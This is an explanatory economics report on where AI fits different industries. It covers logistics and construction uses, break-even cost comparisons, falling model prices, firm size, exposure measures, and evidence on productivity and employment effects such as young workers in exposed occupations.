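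The same predictions help with scheduling, because warehouse managers who know when a truck will arrive can have staff ready to unload it. Cameras at a depot gate can track containers by reading their numbers, which may be one reason French transport firms favoured computer vision. Text analysis can copy details from delivery notes and customs forms into a firm's records. Mistakes in this work usually cause a delay or need correcting, so a firm can start using the software before it is very reliable.

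A haulier may not know that its routing software contains AI. Project Eluna, which Amazon announced together with Blue Jay, is easier to recognise as AI. It is software that advises the people who run warehouse operations.

### Building sites

A car factory brings every car to the same robot, but a builder has to take machines to a new place for each job. The ground may be uneven and the weather bad, and a doorway that was clear yesterday may be blocked by plasterboard today. Mistakes are also harder to undo. A drill can hit a hidden cable, and a badly fitted pipe may be closed up behind a wall and leak two years later.

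Small error rates add up over a long job. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) tested a robot that stocks supermarket shelves. It handled more than 98% of items correctly but completed only 87% of its tasks, which averaged about ten items each. A robot with an independent 2% chance of error at each step would finish a 100-step construction job without a mistake only about 13% of the time. The supermarket robot also had printed markers to guide it, which would be hard to keep in place and visible on a building site.

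Many uses of AI in construction therefore involve observing and planning the work instead of doing it. In progress tracking, someone walks through the site with a camera, and software compares the images with a digital model of the building. If an electrician bills for 400 sockets and the software finds 350, the main contractor can check 50 places instead of 400, though some of the missing sockets may be hidden behind materials.

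Estimating software uses computer vision to count doors and measure walls on drawings, then predicts the cost from past prices. Accuracy matters because margins are thin. If a contractor bids $10 million and expects to make 4%, underestimating the costs by about 4% wipes out the profit. Past jobs can be a misleading guide, because a contractor learns the true cost only of the jobs it wins, and it is most likely to win those it has priced too low.

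Safety monitoring uses cameras to spot people without helmets or too close to a digger. A missed warning could be fatal, so the cameras can add to barriers and training but not replace them. Frequent false alarms would also lead workers to ignore the warnings.

Subcontracting makes it harder to train models for any of these uses. A main contractor typically hires separate firms for the foundations, wiring and plumbing, and each keeps its own records of hours, prices and faults. An electrician who shares the true hours may be paid less for the next job. The firms stop working together when the building is finished, so nobody may have the records to trace a later leak back to the design or the work. Progress tracking partly avoids this problem, because the main contractor can photograph everyone's work itself.

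### What "does not apply" means

American firms that do not plan to use AI most often say that it does not apply to their business. Garcia Luna reports that roughly 20% have safety concerns and a similar share say they lack knowledge of what AI can do. The true share lacking knowledge is probably higher, because an owner who has never heard of software that measures walls on drawings has no reason to report a gap in knowledge and may instead say that AI does not apply.

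The answer is often accurate for the physical work. A roofer can't buy a general-purpose robot that lays tiles on any roof, and learning more about AI would not change that. The answer is less convincing for bids and invoices. By the time the Census Bureau asked for reasons, it had already broadened its main question, which prompted firms to think beyond their core work.

But a firm that wrongly assumes AI can't help in its office may lose little. Suppose a chatbot would save one hour of paperwork a week at a building firm whose three people work 120 hours a week in total. At $40 an hour, that is worth about $2,000 a year, far more than a typical subscription costs, but it is less than 1% of the firm's working time.

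A survey could separate the two meanings by showing a random half of firms some examples of AI in their own trade before asking whether it applies to them. If far fewer of those firms said no, many firms in the other half must be saying no because they don't know what is available. The answers will also change as new products reach the market. A small haulier that said in 2025 that AI could not do its driving was right, because it could not buy a driverless truck. Aurora plans to start switching customers in 2027 to a subscription that lets them run their own driverless trucks, so the same answer may soon be wrong for some long-distance routes.

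## What decides whether a capability fits an industry

Once hauliers can buy driverless trucks, they still have to decide whether one is worth the money. That depends on how far it would drive each year, what a crash would cost, and whether the haulier has the staff and depots to run it. Firms in other industries face similar questions about AI, and the answers depend on five conditions: usable data, enough volume to spread the fixed costs, the cost of errors and of checking for them, complementary assets, and rules and liability. Complementary assets are what a firm needs besides the AI, such as cloud computing, skilled staff and redesigned processes.

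The table compares one application from each of the six cases.

| Industry and application | Data | Volume | Errors and checking | Complementary assets | Rules and liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing: inspecting parts | Pictures of good and defective parts | High in car plants, low in job shops | Workers check only rejected parts | Cameras and changes to the line | Few special rules |
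| Banking and insurance: detecting fraud | Past payments with known outcomes | Very high | Many false alarms, each cheap to check | Staff who can build models | Model testing, but an exemption from the AI Act's high-risk rules |
| Retail and telecoms: answering customers | Accounts and past conversations | High at large companies | Staff can take over, but some customers get annoyed | Links to old account systems | Identity checks and limits on refunds |
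| Health care: reading scans | Digital scans with diagnoses | High in screening programmes | Misses are serious, and checking means reading the scan again | Scanners and image archives | Device approval; the radiologist is generally responsible |
| Software and professional services: changing code | The code and its history | High | Tests catch many mistakes cheaply | A good set of tests | Few special rules for most code |
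| Transport and construction: driving trucks | Recordings from earlier drives | High on busy routes | A crash can kill | Sensors, depots and remote staff | Permission to drive; liability for crashes |

All six applications have usable data, at least in large companies, so data alone can't explain why programmers use AI so much more than hauliers do. The applications differ most clearly in how serious errors are and how much work it takes to check the output. But the choice of application matters as much as the industry. The last row would look much more favourable if it were about scheduling deliveries instead of driving trucks.

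The table also can't show which condition matters most, because the industries differ in several ways at once. Comparisons within an industry are better for that. A hospital has the same managers and a similar budget for imaging software and AI scribes, so the faster spread of scribes probably comes from differences in checking and payment.

### The break-even condition

Most of the five conditions can be put into money. An AI system pays for itself if:

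**yearly value of the work saved > building cost ÷ years of use + maintenance + running costs + checking and errors**

Poor data and missing assets make a system more expensive to build, and rules can add tests and checks. Higher volume increases the value of the work saved but hardly changes the cost of building the system. If the system also improves quality or brings in sales, the firm can add those benefits to the value of the work saved. A legal ban is the only factor that this comparison of value and cost doesn't cover.

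Suppose an insurer spends $600,000 a year on clerks who copy details from claim letters, and AI could do 80% of that work. The system costs $500,000 to build and lasts five years. The table compares this insurer with one that receives a tenth as many letters. It also shows what would happen to the large insurer if the AI model cost one-thirteenth as much, or if checking took three times as long.

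| Yearly amounts | Large insurer | Small insurer | Large insurer, cheaper model | Large insurer, slower checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of work saved | $480,000 | $48,000 | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| Building | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Maintenance | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Running the model | $26,000 | $2,600 | $2,000 | $26,000 |
| Checking and errors | $120,000 | $12,000 | $120,000 | $360,000 |
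| Gain or loss | $174,000 gain | $126,600 loss | $198,000 gain | $66,000 loss |

The small insurer loses money because it has the same fixed costs for a tenth of the benefit. To break even, an insurer would need about 48% as many letters as the large one, or 44% if the model were free.

More volume can make up for slow checks only if checking takes less time than the original work. In the last column, the insurer would break even with 1.7 times as many letters. A radiologist who has to examine every scan again saves no time, so more scans would not help.

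Firms can also share the fixed costs. If ten small insurers used the same system, each would pay $16,000 a year for building and maintenance and gain about $17,400. A supplier could sell the system to all of them if it didn't have to rebuild much of it for each one.

### Why a bakery would not have bought a camera

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar condition to computer vision across American businesses. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated exposure, meaning how much work AI could do or assist. Svanberg and colleagues wanted to know how much of that work would be worth automating.

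"Beyond AI Exposure" identifies 414 tasks in American businesses that computer vision might do, such as checking products for damage. People familiar with the tasks said how accurate a system would have to be. The paper then estimates what such a system would cost over five years and compares this with the pay of the workers it would replace.

The study gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, so a camera that spotted spoiled food could save about $14,000 a year. A typical system in the study cost $1.765 million to build and about $243,000 a year to maintain. With the build cost spread over five years without interest, the total is about $596,000 a year. A bakery would need more than 200 bakers for the savings to cover that, even before paying for data and computing.

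The same problem was common across the economy. About 36% of jobs included at least one task that computer vision might do, but only 8% included one that was worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues found that firms would gain from automating 23% of vision work, measured by the pay for it. That share would rise to 49% if data and computing were free and only a small team of engineers was needed. Even then, a system would cost about $156,000 a year, which is what 54 bakers are paid for the time they spend checking ingredients.

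The 23% estimate is now mainly of historical interest, and it was uncertain even in 2024. Its engineering costs came from a single project, which predicted time series and did not use computer vision. When Svanberg and colleagues assumed engineering costs were 80% lower, the share was still no more than 33%. But they considered only systems that completely replace a person on a task. A camera that found half of the spoiled ingredients would not meet that standard, but it might still be useful to a baker.

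A follow-up study, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), allowed for partial automation by letting firms choose how accurate a system should be and leave the remaining work to people. It estimated that a firm acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate about 11% of vision work, again measured by pay. The two studies used different models, so the results don't show that AI had become less worthwhile since 2024.

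Most of the savings in the second study came from partial automation. Going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost far more than reaching good accuracy. If the insurer automated 95% of the work instead of 80%, it would save at most another $90,000 a year. If the improvement cost more than that, the insurer would do better to keep some clerks.

Li and colleagues also found that much more automation becomes worthwhile when many firms share a system. This may be one reason a small shop can get AI through its till software years before it could afford to build a forecasting model. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary of the 2024 study, describes two phases in which firms first automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate, and progress then slows until costs fall a lot or someone finds a new way to sell the technology.

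### What falling model prices leave unchanged

The cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI, has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to an estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. In January 2025, a model that could answer 75% of the questions on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, an equally good model cost 0.04 cents per question.

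Costs fall more slowly for abilities that AI has had for some time. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance fell 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. An insurer that wants to use AI to copy details from letters should probably expect a fall closer to the slower rate. The tests also covered mathematics, science and games such as chess, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of office work.

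The prices customers pay have fallen less. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected about 21,000 published prices for 3,208 models. The price of the same model fell by about 10% a year. Adjusted for improvements in quality, prices fell by an estimated 52% or so a year. But the cost of a completed task stopped falling, because newer "reasoning" models write far more text before they answer, and customers pay by the amount of text.

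These results are compatible with Epoch AI's because the two measure different things. Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while many customers keep their old model or move to one that does more work. Zhu's adjustment for quality also depends on which tests are used. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data changed the yearly estimate by about two-thirds.

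A firm may therefore have to switch models to get lower prices, and switching takes work. The insurer would have to test the new model on old letters and perhaps rewrite its instructions. A bank might also need staff outside the project to approve the change.

Most of the other costs remain even when the model is very cheap. Running the model makes up less than 9% of the large insurer's costs in the example above. For the bakery, computing would cost no more than about $240 a year under the formula that Svanberg and colleagues used, so a 13-fold fall in price would save at most about $220. The main costs are connecting the system to the firm's other software, preparing data, training staff and checking results. Castellacci notes that systems that interpret images or sound also need cameras or other sensors, and engineers to install them.

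Better AI can reduce some of these costs. Coding agents can write some of the software that connects two systems, and a more accurate model needs fewer checks. But people still have to agree on who handles a disputed claim, and someone has to mount the camera above the conveyor. These costs will probably fall more slowly than the price of running a model.

### Digital tools and the size of the firm

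Large firms can spread fixed costs over more work, so they should be especially likely to use the kinds of AI that cost a lot to set up. The French surveys for 2020 and 2022 support this. Calvino and Fontanelli used the same kind of model as for business functions to relate the use of each AI technology to a firm's size, age and other digital tools. The table shows differences in the probability of using each technology, in percentage points, and a dash means no statistically significant difference. Enterprise systems are software for managing a firm's resources or customer relations.

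| AI technology | More common in larger firms? | Firms with cloud computing | Firms with enterprise systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning on records | yes | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Automation and decision support | yes | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Computer vision | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Autonomous movement | yes | – | – |
| Text analysis | weakly | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Speech recognition | no | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Text generation | no | 0.3 | 0.6 |

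The differences look small because few French firms used any of these technologies. For AI of any kind, the difference was 4.9 percentage points for cloud computing and 4.2 for enterprise systems, compared with an overall adoption rate of 6.2%. A tenfold difference in the number of employees was associated with a difference of about 3 points.

Larger firms are more likely to use AI partly because they have more departments that might use it. If each department has a 5% chance of using AI, a firm with one department has a 5% chance of using it somewhere, while a firm with ten has about a 40% chance. But this should apply to language tools as well as to cameras and robots, so the lack of a link between firm size and the use of speech recognition or text generation suggests that fixed costs matter too. The comparison is imperfect because Calvino and Fontanelli held a firm's other AI technologies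 constant, which may hide part of the effect of size.

Firms that used cloud computing and enterprise systems were more likely to use language tools, but larger firms were not. A small firm could use them, but was more likely to if its records were already digital. These figures predate ChatGPT, which people can use through a web browser, so the link with these systems may now be weaker for simple uses such as writing advertisements.

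*AI adoption in America*, by McElheran, Li and colleagues, found a similar pattern in 2017 data on 447,000 firms. It compared firms in the same state and narrowly defined industry. Firms that kept at least one type of information in digital form were 2 percentage points more likely to use AI, and those that bought cloud services were 5 points more likely. The largest 1% of firms in an industry were almost 9 points more likely to use AI than firms smaller than the median.

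As one would expect, voice recognition was most common in health care and legal services, where people dictate notes and letters. But machine vision was most common in technical and trade schools, which is harder to explain by data or operational need.

Having data is not enough for an industry to adopt AI. In 2017 finance, insurance and real estate ranked highly for digital information, yet fewer than 6% of firms in that group used AI to produce goods or services. That figure may understate AI use in finance, because the group includes many small estate agents and brokers, and some lenders may not have counted older statistical models as AI. Similarly, most American factories kept digital production records in 2021 but did not use AI.

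These studies can't show whether cloud computing leads firms to use AI or whether firms buy cloud computing because they plan to use AI. Good management could also lead firms to adopt both. The French sample changes each year, so Calvino and Fontanelli could not see which tools firms adopted first.

Lo Turco and Sterlacchini partly solve this problem, because they measured French firms' digital tools before the firms adopted AI. Firms that already sold online or had customer-management software were more likely to start using AI in marketing. That software holds data that marketing AI can use, so the result fits the data explanation better than it fits a general link between AI and modern technology.

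Evidence from Italy suggests that money alone doesn't make up for missing assets. *Technological path dependency in AI adoption* (Brunetti, Dughera and Ricci, 2025) found that fiscal incentives were linked to AI adoption only among firms that were already digitalised. If price were the only obstacle, the incentives should have helped other firms too. But digitalised firms may also be better at finding and claiming government support.

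Firm size is therefore both a rival explanation and part of the cause. A large retailer may use AI because it has a skilled IT department, but also because it can use one forecasting model in 500 shops. A better test would give randomly chosen small firms access to a shared system and help connecting it to their records. If they then used AI almost as much as large firms do, fixed costs and missing assets would explain most of the gap.

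### Rules and who builds the system

Rules seem to slow the use of AI in some industries, but they don't seem to explain most of the differences between industries. Very few American plant managers saw regulation as the main barrier to using AI, and banks kept generative AI out of fraud detection as well as credit scoring, which is more strictly regulated. Rules can even make AI more valuable. For example, limits on drivers' hours make driverless trucks more useful.

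Rules can also affect whether an organisation buys AI or builds it. Castellacci examined a register of 3,611 AI applications that US federal agencies reported for 2025. Of those with a recorded source, agencies had bought 37%, built 36% and combined both approaches for the rest. Agencies don't sell AI, so most of what they built was probably available to buy in some form. An organisation may still build its own if rules prevent sensitive data from leaving it.

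Confidentiality is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The agencies had built 52% of their structured-data systems themselves but only 15% of their systems for interpreting images, sound and sensor readings, though a photograph can be as sensitive as a spreadsheet. They probably had more staff who could build statistical models than vision systems. The register also covers only government agencies, which have stricter data rules than most private firms.

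There is less evidence on liability. A hospital may worry about paying for a missed cancer, and a haulier about paying for a fatal crash, but these cases also involve expensive checks and unreliable technology, so the effect of liability is hard to isolate. It would help to compare places that have the same software but different liability rules. If clinics used Vara's mammogram software much more where the supplier had to pay for its mistakes, that would suggest liability has a separate effect.

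### Adapting a general tool

Two firms in the same industry can buy the same model and have very different costs, because one uses it as sold while the other has to work out a new use for it, as KPMG did with SAP's assistant. The term for this extra work, co-invention, comes from a 1996 study of business computing by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein. They found that suppliers could not easily do the work for customers, because it depended on knowledge of each customer's processes.

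Castellacci uses this idea in a typology of AI applications. It starts with whether the firm bought or built the AI, and whether the application is new to its market or only to the firm.

| | New only to the firm | New to the market |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | Adoption, such as using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot | Co-invention, such as PepsiCo's use of 3D vision |
| Built in-house | Internalisation, such as NASA's software for counting queues | AI innovation, such as an inspection system from Siemens and EthonAI |

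Each of these four types can have one of three aims: making the firm more efficient, serving customers, or searching for new products and knowledge. Each can use one of three kinds of AI: generative, analytical (which predicts or classifies from structured data), or perceptual (which interprets images, sound or sensor readings). That gives 36 combinations.

The kind of AI largely determines which complementary assets a firm needs. Analytical AI needs clean data and people who can interpret the results, even if the firm buys the model. Perceptual AI needs equipment and engineers. Generative AI is easy to start using, but new uses often require people to change how they work. A law firm that wants to sell summaries of court decisions may need little new technology, but it needs an archive, lawyers who can judge the summaries, and managers who can turn them into a service.

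Castellacci expects most applications to be standard products that make existing work more efficient, because these need the fewest assets and their benefits are easiest to show. The federal register partly supports this. Of the 1,140 applications with enough information to classify, 72% were meant to improve efficiency, 22% supported research, and 6% served the public. But the register does not record whether an application was new to its market, so it can't show how rare co-invention is.

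The typology also helps explain why office uses spread across industries faster than core uses. Core processes differ more between industries, and the first firm to use AI in such a process may have to pay for co-invention. If a salmon farm works out how to count sea lice with ordinary vision software, a supplier could turn the method into a product for other salmon farms, but not for dairy farms.

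A capability can start to fit an industry without any improvement in the AI. A use that was too expensive for one firm to develop alone may become worthwhile once a supplier can sell it to a hundred similar firms. Selling the same product to many firms is easiest where they work in similar ways and use the same equipment or software. Radiology departments, for example, already share a standard image format, while each building site has its own layout and mix of subcontractors.

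## Where the economic effects appear first

An AI product that suits many similar firms can spread through an industry long before it changes any economic statistics. AI's effects on an industry can appear in adoption, productivity, employment and prices. These effects need not appear in that order or start in the same industry.

Suppose an accountancy firm buys an AI tool in January, and by June its accountants finish tax returns 20% faster. The firm keeps the same staff and fees, so at first it gains only spare time. In September it hires two trainees instead of four. A year later a competitor cuts its fees, and the firm has to match them. Another firm might hire fewer trainees in January because it expects AI to save time, so its employment would change before its productivity. In a factory, productivity may fall before it rises, a pattern called the J-curve.

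Prices also affect measured productivity. If the accountancy firm passes its savings on to clients by lowering its fees, its revenue per worker may not rise, and statisticians have to adjust for the lower fees to see the gain in output.

### How exposure measures work

Before there was much data on AI use, economists tried to predict AI's effects from descriptions of jobs. In *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) used a survey to link ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, to 52 human abilities, such as memorisation and manual dexterity. An occupation has high exposure if it relies heavily on abilities closely linked to AI. An industry's exposure depends on its mix of occupations.

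The most widely used measure, from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, rates tasks by whether AI could at least halve the time they take without lowering quality. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi describe the scoring in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026). A task scores 1 if a general language model is enough, 0.5 if the model would also need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 if AI could not save that much time. An occupation's score is a weighted average of its tasks' scores.

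Suppose a claims clerk divides the day equally between four tasks. A chatbot could speed up writing letters, so that task scores 1. AI would need extra software to help with checking policies and entering claims, so each scores 0.5. It could not help much with meeting customers, which scores 0. The clerk's score is the average, (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5. It would be 0.25 if tasks that need extra software scored 0, and 0.75 if they scored 1.

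Scoring these tasks 0.5 is a judgement about how much weight to give software that a firm may not have, and no data can settle it. The score also affects who counts as exposed. A newer index by Mouchel and colleagues counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 measure when these tasks score 0.5, but more when they score 0.

### How well exposure predicted use

Exposure measures have predicted fairly well which occupations use generative AI. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, updated November 2026) compared several measures with American workers' own reports of using generative AI. Across 141 occupations, the correlation with use was 0.73 for the 2023 task measure and 0.70 for a version of the Felten measure designed for language models. Each accounts for about half of the variation in use between occupations. Exposure to older kinds of machine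 learning had no correlation with use, so a measure has to match the kind of AI in question.

Exposure is a less reliable guide to industries. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) averages the 2023 task measure across the job ads in each sector. The table compares some of its results with the Census Bureau's adoption rates.

| Sector | Average exposure | Firms using AI, winter 2025–26 to May 2026 |
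|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 0.58 | 34% |
| Information | 0.55 | 40% |
| Manufacturing | 0.45 | about 12% |
| Construction | 0.40 | under 10% |
| Transport and warehousing | 0.29 | under 10% |
| Retail | 0.29 | about 14% |
| Accommodation and food | 0.24 | under 10% |

The exposure measure correctly ranks finance and information highest. But the gap between manufacturing and information is much smaller in exposure than in actual use, and retailers use AI more than builders do even though retailers are less exposed. Job advertisements may explain part of these mismatches, if builders advertise online for project managers but find labourers in other ways. The rest probably comes from factors the measure omits, such as fixed costs and the effort of checking AI's work.

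### Why the leading industry may not matter most

The industry that saves the most with AI need not add the most to national productivity. For small changes, a standard approximation is:

**contribution to aggregate productivity ≈ industry's weight in the economy × its cost saving**

The weight is the industry's sales divided by GDP, and the saving is a percentage of its total costs. This result is Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. The two sectors below are invented.

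| Sector | Weight | Cost saving | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3% | 15% | 0.45% |
| Health care | 20% | 3% | 0.60% |

The software sector saves five times as large a share of its costs as health care does but contributes less to total savings. It would have to save 20% of its costs to match health care. The health sector could save 3% without using AI for any diagnosis if paperwork made up 15% of its costs and AI made that paperwork 20% cheaper. Modest savings in support functions can therefore add up to more than a large change in one industry's core function.

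Differences between sectors seem to be smaller than in this example. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American executives, mostly chief financial officers. The executives' answers imply that AI raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in high-skill services, especially finance, and by about 0.4% in low-skill services, manufacturing and construction. If the second group were twice the size of the first, the two would contribute equally to overall productivity growth.

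The formula is less accurate for large changes because they alter the weights. If software became half as expensive and customers bought no more of it, the sector's weight would fall from 3% to 1.5%, and later savings would count for half as much. The formula also assumes that people whose time AI frees find equally productive work elsewhere. It leaves out the cost of reorganising a firm and the value of new products. For example, a small saving in drug research could matter far more than its weight suggests if it led to a better medicine.

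Forecasts can differ widely even when economists use a similar framework. Baslandze and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's prediction that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate that it will add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year. The top of that range adds up to about 13% over a decade, roughly twenty times Acemoglu's maximum. The main uncertainty is how much work AI will do and how much it will save.

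### Productivity gains that do not reach profits

Most people who use AI at work think it helps them, but many companies have yet to see the benefit in their accounts. In a McKinsey survey published in August 2026, eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. Only 37% said it had affected their organisation's operating profit at all, about the same share as a year earlier.

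Executives reported a similar gap in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues. Their average estimate of AI's productivity gain in 2025 was 1.8%, more than their reported changes in revenue and employment would imply. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue takes time to catch up. Some firms may also have passed savings on to customers, or improved their work without charging more for it. For example, if a lawyer saves an hour drafting a contract and spends it checking the draft, the work improves but the firm earns the same fixed fee.

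Other executives see less effect. In Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues' *Firm Data on AI* (2026), more than 80% of firms reported that AI had changed neither employment nor productivity in the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

Official industry statistics can't yet show clearly where AI's economic effects appear first. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, found that productivity grew faster after 2021 in the American industries that used AI most. But their data ended in 2023, when only 4.4% of companies used AI, so AI is unlikely to explain much of the difference. The results were also weaker under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

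More detailed data may help show AI's economic effects. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels divided each industry by state and found that output had grown faster since 2020 where more workers reported using AI. They did not find the same pattern with the Census Bureau's industry-wide rates of AI use. The starting date is again a problem, because the growth began before generative AI was in common use.

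### Helping with tasks and cutting jobs

American firms mostly use AI to help people with their existing work. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 66% of firms that use AI do so only for this purpose. Among firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. Just 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

Job cuts were more common at firms that used AI in more business functions or invested more in their AI operations. Workers' use of AI across more tasks had no significant link with job cuts after controlling for those two measures. One explanation is that a chatbot may save each of 40 employees half an hour a day without making any of them unnecessary, while a system that reads invoices, enters them and answers suppliers' questions could replace most of one clerk's job. But the link does not prove that wider use causes job cuts, because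 a firm that already wants to reduce costs may also use AI in more functions.

The 2% figure gives each firm equal weight, so it mostly reflects small firms. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, large companies expected AI to reduce their workforces in 2026, while small ones expected modest growth. When the responses were weighted to represent the whole economy, the expected fall in employment was less than 0.4%.

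Companies have also tended to expect more job cuts than they make. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. The share expecting cuts in the next year has since risen to 39%. If companies are overestimating cuts by the same proportion as before, fewer than half of those expecting cuts will make them.

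Even very capable AI does not necessarily reduce employment in an occupation. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Most AI medical devices authorised in the United States are now for radiology, yet Germany's breast-screening programme is still short of radiologists. The shortage suggests that AI has not made radiologists redundant, though it does not show whether the number of jobs has risen or fallen.

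Employment of radiologists is hard to predict partly because it depends on demand for scans. If AI cut the reading work per scan by 44%, as in the Swedish trial, radiologists would need about 79% more scans to spend as long reading as before. Demand would ordinarily take years to grow that much. But radiologists also perform procedures and advise other doctors, and most hospitals don't use AI in a way that saves nearly as much reading time.

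### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest signs of an effect on employment are among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure on the 2023 task measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups therefore ended about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

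Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were largest in occupations where people mostly used Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly used it to support their own work.

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that rising interest rates are a better explanation. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They found that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared and just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates. Information, finance and professional services, which they consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs, employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations and less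 than 2% of those in the least exposed.

They also point out that any hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group most. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. A quarter of the 22-to-25 group turns 26, and nobody replaces them. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. So a gap that appears only among young workers is weak evidence of an effect from AI.

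The interest-rate explanation also has problems. The gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026 by the same measure, long after rates had peaked. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation was to interest rates, the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups stayed at about 18 percentage points. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on government records, estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment by mid-2025.

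Adjusting for education makes more difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved to about 9 percentage points and was no longer significant at the 5% level. Something other than AI that affects graduate jobs could therefore explain much of the gap. But AI is especially good at the written work many graduates do, so the adjustment may also remove some of AI's own effect.

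Dominski and colleagues found a decline in employment in a different group, mostly young office and customer-service workers without a degree. They used a national household survey and an exposure measure that they updated as AI improved. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of additional exposure, which is roughly the gap in exposure between an average office job and an average computer job. Technical occupations contributed little to the decline, and graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the exposed occupations.

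The same method found no such decline between 2017 and 2022, which is evidence against the decline being part of a longer trend. But adjusting for how common remote work was in each occupation removed up to half the effect. Dominski and colleagues also cite administrative studies from the Nordic countries that found little effect on young workers.

If AI is reducing the need for clerks and call-centre staff, young people without degrees would suffer as well as graduates. This weakens the argument in the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026), which takes rising unemployment in both groups as a sign that AI is not responsible. AI probably accounts for some of the decline in the United States, but the 19% gap also includes the effects of education, remote work and the wider hiring slowdown.

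### What firms expect

Like manufacturers, firms in education and wholesale trade expected to catch up a little. In November 2025, according to Goldschlag, they expected AI use to rise by 5 to 6 percentage points within six months, compared with about 3 points for firms in finance and professional services. These differences are uncertain because the sector figures have standard errors of 1 to 3 points.

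Firms' predictions of AI use have been fairly accurate for the economy as a whole. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that predictions were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. A 2-point error matters more in the early surveys, when fewer than 5% of firms used AI. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected AI use to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%.

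Firms' predictions then became more accurate. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. But TechInformed also reports that firms in finance and professional services had underestimated their own growth. The leading industries may therefore have kept more of their lead than the forecasts implied.

Firms' reasons for adopting AI are a poorer guide to its later economic effects. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared early adopters' stated reasons for using AI in 2016–18 with later results in their industries. TechInformed reports that industries where firms had wanted to automate labour did not later show a significant relative fall in labour's contribution to growth. Productivity grew faster in industries where firms had wanted to offer more goods or services.

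### Industries or occupations

AI's effects could appear first in particular industries, such as finance and information, or in particular occupations across industries, such as clerical work and customer service. These two patterns can look the same in industry statistics. Suppose AI reduces the need for clerks by 10% everywhere. An insurer where clerks make up 30% of staff would need 3% fewer workers, while a builder where they make up 5% would need 0.5% fewer. The statistics would show a larger effect in insurance, even though AI had affected clerks equally in both industries.

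Comparisons that account for industry are more informative. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses a 2024 survey of European workers and finds that workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to use generative AI. Adjusting for industry, skills and workplace characteristics roughly halved the link, but it remained clear. *You're (not) Hired* finds that higher exposure was associated with fewer young hires in most American sectors. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found persists when technology firms are excluded.

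Employers' expectations also fit the occupational pattern. Executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026) expected AI to reduce hiring of workers without degrees by 1.8% in professional and business services, and to reduce the need for graduates by 1.0% in manufacturing and 1.2% in retail and wholesale trade. Many workers without degrees at law firms are in support functions, as are many graduates at manufacturers and retailers. Baslandze and colleagues also found that executives expected routine clerical work's share of employment to fall by more than 2 percentage points over three years.

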